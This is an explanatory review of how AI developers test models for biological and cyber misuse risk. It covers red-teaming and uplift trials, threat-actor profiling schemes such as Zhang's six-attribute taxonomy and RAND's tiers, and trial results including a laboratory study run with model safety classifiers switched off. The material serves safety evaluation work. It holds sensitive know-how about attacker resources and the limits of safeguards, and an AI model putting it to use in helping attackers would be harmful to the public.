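# Testing AI misuse risk across the range of users and the tools they will have

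## Why a misuse test depends on who is tested and with what tools

Misuse testing checks whether an AI system would help people cause serious harm on purpose. AI developers and government institutes do most of this testing before a new model goes on sale, focusing on biological weapons and cyberattacks. A test might consist of several hundred questions on virology, an attempt by the model to break into a practice computer network, or a laboratory exercise in which only some participants have the model's help. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards stop or deter misuse, and include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring accounts and checking who the customers are.

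Misuse testers observe a limited number of people or automated runs, under conditions they have chosen, to estimate what anyone could do with the released product over the following months or years. Only a tiny share of users will be threat actors, the field's term for people or groups who might attempt misuse, and nobody has a list of them, so testers have to work with stand-ins. They also have to guess which tools will be used, since users will connect the product to search engines, databases and programs of their own. A reassuring result therefore applies to the released product only if the participants resemble the people who might misuse it and the tools in the test resemble the tools those people will have.

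### Automated tests, red-teaming and uplift trials

The three main testing methods are automated assessments, red-teaming and human uplift evaluations, as listed in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, a 2024 document from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each method involves its own assumptions about the user and the tools, and reports of results do not always state them.

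In an automated test, a program puts a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model and usually scores the answers as well. Such tests are quick and easy to repeat. UK AISI regards them as broad but shallow, useful for deciding where to look more closely. No user takes part, so anyone who treats the score as a measure of misuse risk is assuming, perhaps without noticing, a user who words the question as well as the test's author did, recognises a good answer and can act on it. Having people grade the answers does not test what users can do with them either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Google asked specialists to assess its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but nobody tried to use the answers.

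Exam-style tests typically give the model no tools, while tests of longer tasks use whatever scaffold the test's author built. (A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps.) Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that attackers might use other set-ups and may build better ones. They also found many test questions implausibly worded. Some tests ask for step-by-step instructions for making money with ransomware, whereas a working intruder is more likely to ask how to search part of a Linux system for access keys.

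In red-teaming, experts act as adversaries to look for harmful abilities or weak safeguards in a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that red-teaming usually differs from other capability tests because the testers imitate a particular threat actor. These testers know what to ask for and notice when the model gets it wrong. They use the tools the developer gives them, which may not match those in the finished product. Vaccaro and colleagues also object that red-teaming exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether anyone could use it, and that the reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. An expert's success shows that the model can produce the material, but it is weak evidence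 of how much the model would help a beginner, who might never get the material out, or another expert, who might not need it.

An uplift trial measures uplift, the difference that access to an AI makes, by comparing people who have access with similar people who do the same tasks without it. Participants are usually assigned to the two groups at random. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the control group uses existing resources such as internet search, and that the tasks can take place on a computer or in a laboratory. Of the three methods, only this one measures what people achieve, and the participants stand in for the users. UK AISI refers to "representative users" and gives novices and computer science undergraduates as examples. Undergraduates may represent curious amateurs quite well but are likely to be poor substitutes for the staff of a state laboratory.

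An uplift trial measures the difference in performance between the AI group and the control group, so it will understate uplift if the AI group has poor tools and overstate it if the control group does. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want the AI group to use the same interface that customers will get. They also want a third arm in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the participants contributed anything or only passed on the model's output. They ask researchers to fix in advance, and where possible vary, the conditions most likely to raise uplift, including practice with the model, scaffolds, extra computing time and further training on the subject.

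### The model and the system around it

Much confusion about test results comes from using the same word for a model and a system. A model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. A system is the model plus everything its operator has put around it, such as the chat window, standing instructions, filters, web search, the ability to run code, and sometimes other models. If these additions let the model pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, the system is called an agent. Most developers sell systems, and people misuse those systems, but many published scores describe a model in a set-up that no customer will see.

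Filters make a system safer than the bare model, and tools can make it more dangerous. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so each user, rather than the developer, decides what system to build around it and can leave the filters out.

Tools and skill can also substitute for each other. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a user may supply an ability the model lacks, or may hand that part of the work to other people or other AI systems. A good programmer can write a scaffold that the product lacks, and a well-equipped product can do work that a beginner could not do alone. This makes it risky to test users and tools separately. A developer that tests novices only with the chat window and experts only with the full agent will not learn what novices can do with the full agent.

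### Two demands with a short history

Coverage of users requires that a test, or a set of tests, include people like each of the groups who might attempt serious misuse. These groups can be described by their skill, money, time and so on. Coverage of tools requires that the test include the tools those groups will have. Not everyone accepts that a test must meet both requirements in full, and some argue that testers need only get more out of a model than attackers would. Both requirements were proposed before the large trials of 2025 and 2026.

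Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, wrote in 2023 that evaluators should study a model both with and without additions such as external tools, other models and output filters. They added that a developer who later gives a released model access to more tools should test it again before the update goes out if the change could increase risk. They conceded that such testing can never be complete, since a model might later use another model that does not exist yet as a tool. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, cites an example from Sharkey and colleagues of a model with internet access, which can do more, including more harm, and so probably needs more stringent tests than the same model without it.

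The 2023 paper said less about users. It asked for tests that cover as many plausible routes to extreme harm as possible and accepted that some tests need people to interact with the model, but its list of desirable qualities does not specify which people. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers to describe the user (expertise, technical knowledge, demographics, state of mind), the model and the surrounding system separately. It also warned that a result from one sample may not hold for another population. Its review of 21 studies of people interacting with AI supported this warning. About half of the studies compared groups of users, often only after the data had been collected, and few targeted a specific population or justified their choice of participants.

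Ibrahim and colleagues sketched a study of whether AI helps people write persuasive political messages. It would recruit both college students and political consultants, and some of each group would write with a language model and some without. A researcher could then compare the uplift in the two groups. Ibrahim and colleagues gave less attention to differences between AI systems because they saw little variety in 2024, though they expected that to change.

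In the same year, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) made a similar request of red teams in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by Google DeepMind. Red-teaming at the time consisted largely of single attacks, each aimed at one rule in a company's safety policy. They called for simulations of whole operations, with "a range of attacker profiles, goals and capabilities", and suggested also attacking the infrastructure around the model. They added that many kinds of misuse would arise from how people integrate assistants into other software, and that developers should not rely too heavily on precautions taken before release.

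### Putting numbers on what a test leaves out

None of these works says how much a tester loses by covering only some users or some tools. A formula from ordinary risk analysis helps here:

expected harm = the sum, over all groups of actors, of (number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success)

The harm that AI adds is this sum with AI minus the same sum without it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the formula as a common standard for the danger thresholds that AI companies set. They add up harm across routes of attack, and for cyberattacks they sort the attackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack in large numbers up to states. They use their own estimates as inputs to illustrate the formula, which still works as a way to add up harm if those estimates are wrong.

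The following example uses invented numbers throughout. Each person or team makes one attempt.

| Group | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4 |
| Trained people | 50 | 2% | 6% | 2 |
| Expert teams | 2 | 30% | 40% | 0.2 |

The expected number of successful attacks is 2.6 without AI and 8.8 with it, so AI adds 6.2. Even a well-run trial with only novices would detect 4 of these and miss a little over a third. A trial with only experts would miss nearly all of them.

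The figures so far count every success equally. If an expert team's success does 100 times as much harm as anyone else's, because the team aims at a larger target or makes a worse weapon, the added harm becomes 4, 2 and 20 units, and the experts account for 77% of it. The novice trial then covers only about 15% of the added harm, even though its results have not changed. Which participants a tester needs therefore depends partly on the harm per success, which an uplift trial does not measure.

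The example also shows a weakness in a popular way of reporting results, which is to divide performance with AI by performance without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this ratio, which is easy to understand and to compare across tasks. They treat a rise from zero as a special warning, since someone previously incapable has become capable. In the table the ratios are 5 for novices, 3 for trained people and 1.3 for expert teams. Ranking the groups by these ratios puts the experts last, even though they account for most of the harm in the second version of the example.

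Tools affect the formula mainly through the chance of success. A serious attack has several steps that must all succeed, so Anterola and colleagues multiply together the chances of success at each step. In an example that again uses invented numbers, a person would manage three of an attack's four steps 90% of the time each and the fourth only 1% of the time, so the whole attack would succeed in about 0.7% of attempts. A tool that raises the weak step to 10% raises the overall chance to about 7%, whereas a tool that raises one of the strong steps to 99% raises it only to about 0.8%. Leaving a tool out of a test may therefore change the result tenfold or hardly at all, depending on whether the tool helps with the step that holds people back. That step will often differ between a novice and an expert, which is one more reason to test combinations of users and tools.

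Language models write phishing emails well, and in early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for evidence that this had increased phishing. The FBI had recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and a separate monitoring group had seen attacks drop sharply after a free supplier of web domains shut down. They suggest that writing the emails was probably not what limited scammers. They acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, and their figures are now old.

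The way a company releases a model also affects the estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for access through a public API and lower for access limited to vetted customers. The factor can be higher for open weights, because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its protections and build it into autonomous tools.

### How many people try

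The table kept the number of attempts fixed, but AI may change that too. If easy access to expert advice raised the number of novices who try the task from 1,000 to 2,000, the novices' added successes would rise from 4 to 9. A trial cannot measure this, because its organisers decide how many people attempt the task.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the effect. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and splits the risk into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk across the nine. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Amateur phishing had the largest increase in risk with the AI of late 2025. For ransomware, the number of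 attackers targeting small firms grew, while the number targeting large firms hardly changed.

These results are tentative. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of the nine models, and language models simulating experts supplied the uplift estimates for the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. The simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average for chances of success, but as much as 70% lower for quantities. Trials with human participants can improve the estimates of success, but estimates of how many people will try have so far depended mostly on this kind of judgement.

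## Describing the people who might misuse a system

Before recruiting anyone, the designer of a misuse test has to decide what participants should already know, how long they get and what equipment they may use. This requires a profile, a description specific enough that two people reading it would recruit roughly the same participants. Phrases such as "bad actor" or "low-skilled attacker" are too vague for this. Cybersecurity specialists have long catalogued attackers, mostly by what they did in past intrusions. The people who might misuse a new AI model have not yet done so, so testers have to describe them by the skills and resources they could bring to an attempt.

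*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a standard form for profiling people who might misuse a model. The work began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, and Zhang wrote it mainly for developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The form has six attributes, each divided into tiers, and covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

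| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing products | Runs a model independently | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's parameters | Does what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan | Works and solves problems alone | Mastery and invention |
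| Organisational capacity | 1–4 people sharing all the work | 4–12, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | Over 100, with institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available | Restricted or institutional | Self-controlled, purpose-built | Large permanent facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–50,000 | $50,000–1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
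| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Technical sophistication is skill with AI models, while prior domain knowledge is skill in the harmful field itself, such as virology or breaking into networks. Keeping them separate is useful because an experienced microbiologist may use AI poorly and a good programmer may know no biology. Infrastructure is what people already have, and money determines what else they could buy.

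### How Zhang set the tiers

Zhang took the attributes from four earlier works on attackers and weapons, then looked for evidence on where to divide each one into bands. For money and time, the evidence came from records of real attacks. In a Norwegian study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, which is now one of the dividing lines. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Zhang checked the bands against current prices for computing, malware and laboratory equipment, and regards the top band as provisional because few cases reach it.

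The time bands draw on two sources that measure different things. A database of American terrorism cases has usable dates for 272 plots. About 5% of these took less than a day to plan, a fifth took no more than ten days, and nearly all took no more than three years. For cyberattacks, Zhang used the security company Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them. The median was 14 days in 2025, which excludes anything the intruders did before breaking in. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and uses both sources only as rough guides.

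For the other four attributes, Zhang relied mostly on theory. The knowledge tiers follow research on how people acquire skills and on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Studies found that a lack of tacit knowledge held back past weapons programmes. The organisational tiers adapt an analysis of 254 terrorist groups, and each tier adds one feature, such as a leader or defined roles. The infrastructure tiers mark the steps from access to control to scale. A student who uses a university laboratory, for example, has access but not control, because the university can withdraw that access at any time. For skill with AI, Zhang adapted STIX, a standard vocabulary that companies and governments use to share information about cyber threats.

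Most of the attackers in these records had no capable AI to help them. Zhang expects AI to shorten preparation and therefore included narrow bands at the short end of the time scale. More seriously, Zhang did not test whether different readers understand the tiers the same way by asking several people to classify the same threat actor independently.

### RAND's single scale

One of Zhang's four starting points was a set of five attacker tiers that RAND, an American policy research organisation, published in a 2024 report on protecting AI model parameters from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the tiers and applies them to the theft of research know-how. OC stands for operational capacity.

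| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months (syndicate) | Up to $1 million (syndicate) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
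| OC4: standard operations by leading state bodies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

RAND combined skill, staff, money, infrastructure and access into one scale, on which each tier has all the abilities of the tiers below it. RAND calls this a simplification that allows rough comparison, and advises readers to adjust the scale when the attackers they worry about do not fit it. The simplification suits a company deciding how much to spend on security, because defences that stop a syndicate will usually stop an amateur too.

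Misuse testers cannot reason this way, because uplift does not rise steadily with resources. The third tier would be especially awkward for recruiting participants. It groups a gang of ten professional hackers with a single disgruntled employee because a company needs about the same level of investment to defend against either, but a tester would need entirely different participants to represent them.

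### What a profile changes

The first of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory and has pursued the plan for several months on less than $1,000. Zhang's form shows this person's uneven mix of resources. On RAND's scale, they would be an amateur by headcount and budget, but would match the third tier by time and resemble its insiders by access.

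This description also affects the choice of test. The researcher already knows the biology, so a quiz on textbook virology would show little about what the model adds. Zhang suggests using multi-step agent tasks to test whether the model is useful for planning and as a collaborator. The participants should be doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Zhang does not specify a session length for this case, but someone with months to spare can fail, think about it and try again, which a single afternoon would not allow.

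The other example is a criminal group of five who want money. They are fairly good with AI tools, have between $50,000 and $1 million, rent their infrastructure and want results within a week. They know little about their targets. Zhang therefore recommends testing whether the model speeds up research on a target and lowers the skill needed for particular methods of attack. Questions that test the model's knowledge are worth including in this case. Participants would work over several connected sessions within a short overall time limit, to imitate a team that coordinates but does not stay on one job for long.

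Someone who called both the researcher and the criminals "moderately capable actors" would miss the difference between them and might run the same test for each. But the tiers fit these examples loosely. The researcher has little experience beyond consumer chat products, which matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, yet Zhang assigns the second tier, for people who run their own models. Zhang also places the criminals in the tier for people who control their own infrastructure, although they rent theirs. If the taxonomy's own author applies it this loosely, two companies could easily give the same attacker different profiles.

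Profiles can also affect the details of a test. Zhang suggests giving participants the results of steps the imagined attacker could complete without help, so that they do not fail where the attacker would succeed. Participants also need time to get used to an unfamiliar test environment, or a short session will understate what a prepared attacker could do.

Zhang also asks whether an automated test should count a task as solved when the model succeeds at least once in 5 attempts or at least once in 100. A model that solves a task in 2% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 5 attempts about 10% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. The 5-attempt test better represents an attacker with little time or money, while the 100-attempt test better represents a patient, well-funded attacker who can tell which attempt worked.

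Nobody can test every profile. Five of Zhang's attributes have five tiers and one has four, so the number of combinations is:

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 12,500

Testing every profile with 100 participants each would take 1.25 million people for one model with one set of tools. Many profiles are implausible, such as an organisation of more than 100 people with less than $1,000. Testers can also merge tiers, and Zhang allows ranges such as "up to a month". But even dividing each attribute only into high and low would leave 64 profiles. In practice, a developer will choose a handful based on whom it is worried about.

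### The attackers that AI companies describe

Zhang collected every description of a threat actor from the safety policies of the twelve developers of advanced models that had published one by 21 April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no threat actors for either weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic described attackers who might want chemical or biological weapons, but none who might carry out cyberattacks. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little about the attackers they have in mind, although they have the least control over a model after its release.

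Magic, which develops AI for programming, came closest to a full profile. Its policy describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. A tester could recruit people with those skills and set that budget. Other descriptions are much harder to use. Google DeepMind writes of "low to medium resourced actors", and Meta of both "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" and "a group with extensive resources". Zhang objects that companies often use such labels without explaining what they cover. Microsoft does explain some of its terms, treating an expert as someone with a PhD in a related field and medium skill as a scientific or technical education.

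Company policies define even the least skilled attackers differently. For biological and similar weapons, Amazon refers to anyone who is not a subject expert, while the Abu Dhabi company G42 refers to a person with only introductory experience of biology. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A trial of people with no scientific education would fit Amazon's description but not Anthropic's, yet both companies could report it as a test of "novices".

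Developers sometimes set a danger threshold without describing any attacker. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for instance, it automates whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". This threshold describes the target but not the user. That makes some sense, since the user's skill matters less if the model does all the work, but it gives testers no guidance for cases where a person and a model work together.

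Several of the same companies promise to test realistically, and OpenAI aims to roughly match the most effort that threat actors would put into getting results from a model. Zhang argues that outsiders cannot check such a promise unless the company has specified the threat actor. Regulation also partly determines how hard testers must try.

Part of the survey is already out of date. Zhang read version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which mentioned "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July refers instead to "a well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international universities. Testers now have a budget and a level of training to work with, but no team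 size or time limit. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that hold up against "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", but Anthropic does not explain that phrase or commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

For OpenAI, Zhang used the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 the company added a document on how it complies with Californian and European rules, and that document still describes the framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026). Later that year, OpenAI applied the framework again when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

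### Novices or trained people first

Developers can test only a few profiles, and people in the field disagree about which to test first. Much of the early concern was about novices. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models might soon provide "novice uplift", meaning that people with limited scientific knowledge could make dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic gave a reason for a similar focus when it narrowed its security requirements in May 2025. Its main scenario for chemical and biological weapons involved many users with access to an unguarded model, so the few employees who might be able to steal the model made little difference to the risk.

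Invented figures can illustrate the argument from numbers. Suppose one adult in a million would attempt a biological attack. A country with 100 million adults, of whom 100,000 have relevant laboratory training, would have about 100 untrained would-be attackers and, on average, 0.1 trained ones. The two groups would produce the same number of successful attacks only if a trained attacker were about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as an untrained one.

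A factor of 1,000 is quite possible when untrained people have almost no chance of success. If they succeed once in 100,000 attempts and trained people once in 50, the factor is 2,000, and the trained people account for two thirds of the successes despite being far fewer. The argument also assumes that training and intent are unrelated, but someone determined to carry out an attack may study for it or recruit people who have. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. These cases are better evidence about who gets far enough to do harm than about who tries, because failed attempts by amateurs are rarely recorded.

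Those who would start with trained people also argue that, as models improve, these people should benefit earlier than novices because they know what to ask, notice mistakes and can act on partial help. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may therefore learn about the danger long after it began. Even if novices in a trial fail with AI help, the model may already be useful to a graduate student.

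This argument is persuasive for only some kinds of help. A model that can work out why an experiment failed, or plan around missing equipment, will probably help trained people first. One that mainly explains basic techniques clearly could help novices but not specialists, so a trial of specialists would miss the effect.

Experts can also overlook simple methods. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two American non-profits, made this point in 2024 in comments on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. They wanted subject experts in red teams, partly because many of the malicious actors researchers have identified know their field well. But they warned that specialists in complex cyberattacks might neglect phishing, and that biologists who work on dangerous pathogens might not think of using a model to spread disinformation about an outbreak. They recommended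 adding people who study the social side of these harms, and testers who reflect the diversity of the population.

Which group to test first depends on the decision the test will inform. A developer that needs early warning of when to strengthen its safeguards has good reason to start with people who have some training, especially where the work requires practical skill. An estimate of the total harm after release has to include novices, because there are so many of them that even small changes in their chance of success matter. Novices are also easier to recruit and more alike, so it is tempting to test them first regardless of the decision.

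### Objections to a standard form

Zhang argues that developers can share a taxonomy of attackers without having to think alike or agree on which attackers matter. Two companies can fill in the same form differently, and readers will then see that they disagree. Without a shared vocabulary, both may report a test of "biological misuse risk" while measuring different people against different starting points, and nobody will notice that the results are not comparable. Zhang cites six major agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records. Each agency chose its own criteria, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Researchers had to build a common taxonomy afterwards to find out why the ratings differed.

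The reply works well for a voluntary vocabulary, but Zhang wants companies to describe their attackers by all six attributes in their safety policies and to explain in the report on each new model how the tests matched those descriptions. An outside body would audit both documents and keep a public register, where the profiles would be entered before the results are known. This would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the scores. But it would also encourage companies to focus on whatever the form contains, and a developer whose main worry falls outside the six rows would have to argue for an extra one, which Zhang does allow.

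Motive is the most obvious candidate. Zhang limited the taxonomy to capacities that help people cause harm with AI, so it has no row for motive, although the descriptions of both example attackers include one. The US draft guidance, as CDT and Data & Society quote it, attributes misuse risk partly to "malicious actors' motivations, resources, and constraints". Motive affects the choice of target, how long someone persists after a failure, and which safeguards will deter them. An extortionist who hopes to spend the money has reason to fear an identity check, while someone who expects to die in the attack may not care.

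The profiles also omit language. A model may give worse help in a language it handles poorly, but it may also refuse harmful requests less reliably. An English-only trial would detect neither effect. A profile also doesn't include an estimate of how many people fit it, so the number of attempts has to be estimated from other sources.

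## What trials with human participants have found

Most participants in published uplift trials were students or others with little relevant training. They worked alone for between a few hours and eight weeks. AI made one group of novices several times as accurate on biology questions, but another group with similar models did no better in a laboratory than people who had only the internet.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports one of the earliest comparisons. The company asked 50 biology experts and 50 students questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Within each group, it randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the others to use only the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was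 statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift". GPT-4 is long out of date, but few later trials have tested two levels of skill on the same tasks.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a novice could turn that kind of knowledge into practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest trial of this question so far, run by Active Site, a research non-profit.

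The organisers recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and another third from other sciences or engineering, so most had some scientific background. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and 76 to work without it.

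Both groups could use search engines, databases, textbooks and video sites. The AI group could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The organisers blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask for outside help.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless one. Participants knew what they had to produce but received no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors checked each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from.

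| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three. With so few successes, the data are compatible both with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

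The AI group did better more consistently on smaller steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates at that task narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

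Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the control group would finish. Both groups had lower completion rates than predicted, and the AI group's rate did not reach twice the control group's.

Part of the explanation is in the chat logs, where the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. The AI group therefore asked for materials sooner than the control group but chose the right ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, and the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

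A few able people may also have accounted for most of the full completions. Participants could attempt virus production only after growing cells, so finishing the core tasks meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, only about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the control group would have finished. The actual rates were two to three times as high. The numbers are small, and part of the gap arises because people who dropped out were counted as failing everything. Still, an average over all novices may be a poor guide to the abilities of the most capable ones, who would be the most worrying if they turned to misuse.

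The trial included no trained biologists and no teams. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next. Active Site has suggested extending the method to more skilled people, such as PhD students, and to chemical synthesis and specialised biological design tools.

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found more sign that AI helps. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed the procedure. If AI had made no difference, random assignment alone would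 still have produced a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four. The control group's total is unclear, because the paper describes one further success, which would make two, but gives the total as three. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so the second attempts did not measure what either group could do without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the procedure was too easy to show uplift clearly, since people without AI could mostly manage it. Active Site had the opposite problem with two of its three core tasks, which very few people in either group completed.

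In early sessions, the Los Alamos team offered volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video, but they found it distracting and went back to reading text. The speech and video version also repeatedly gave instructions to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. The o1 model did not make that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

### Novices and experts on written and computer-based tasks

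Trials that take place entirely on a computer have shown larger effects. The best known comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. (The lead author is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of threat actors.)

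Ten of the participants had backgrounds such as English, philosophy or political science. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, with or without AI, and the most demanding tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI could switch between several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and could ask a Gemini research tool to search the web and write reports. The control group used ordinary internet search.

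Across all the tasks, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts without AI scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where novices with AI scored 25% and experts scored 33%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. These results show that AI can make up for missing knowledge on a test, but not how far ahead an expert with AI would be, because none of the experts used AI.

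AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. This result is hard to interpret. The organisers had given every participant the scientific paper that described the central method, so no one had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, about twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biological research, the best model scored 61% and the novices with AI scored 42%. On the pathogen test, the novices and the average model scored nearly the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, but a few participants had found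 those questions online.

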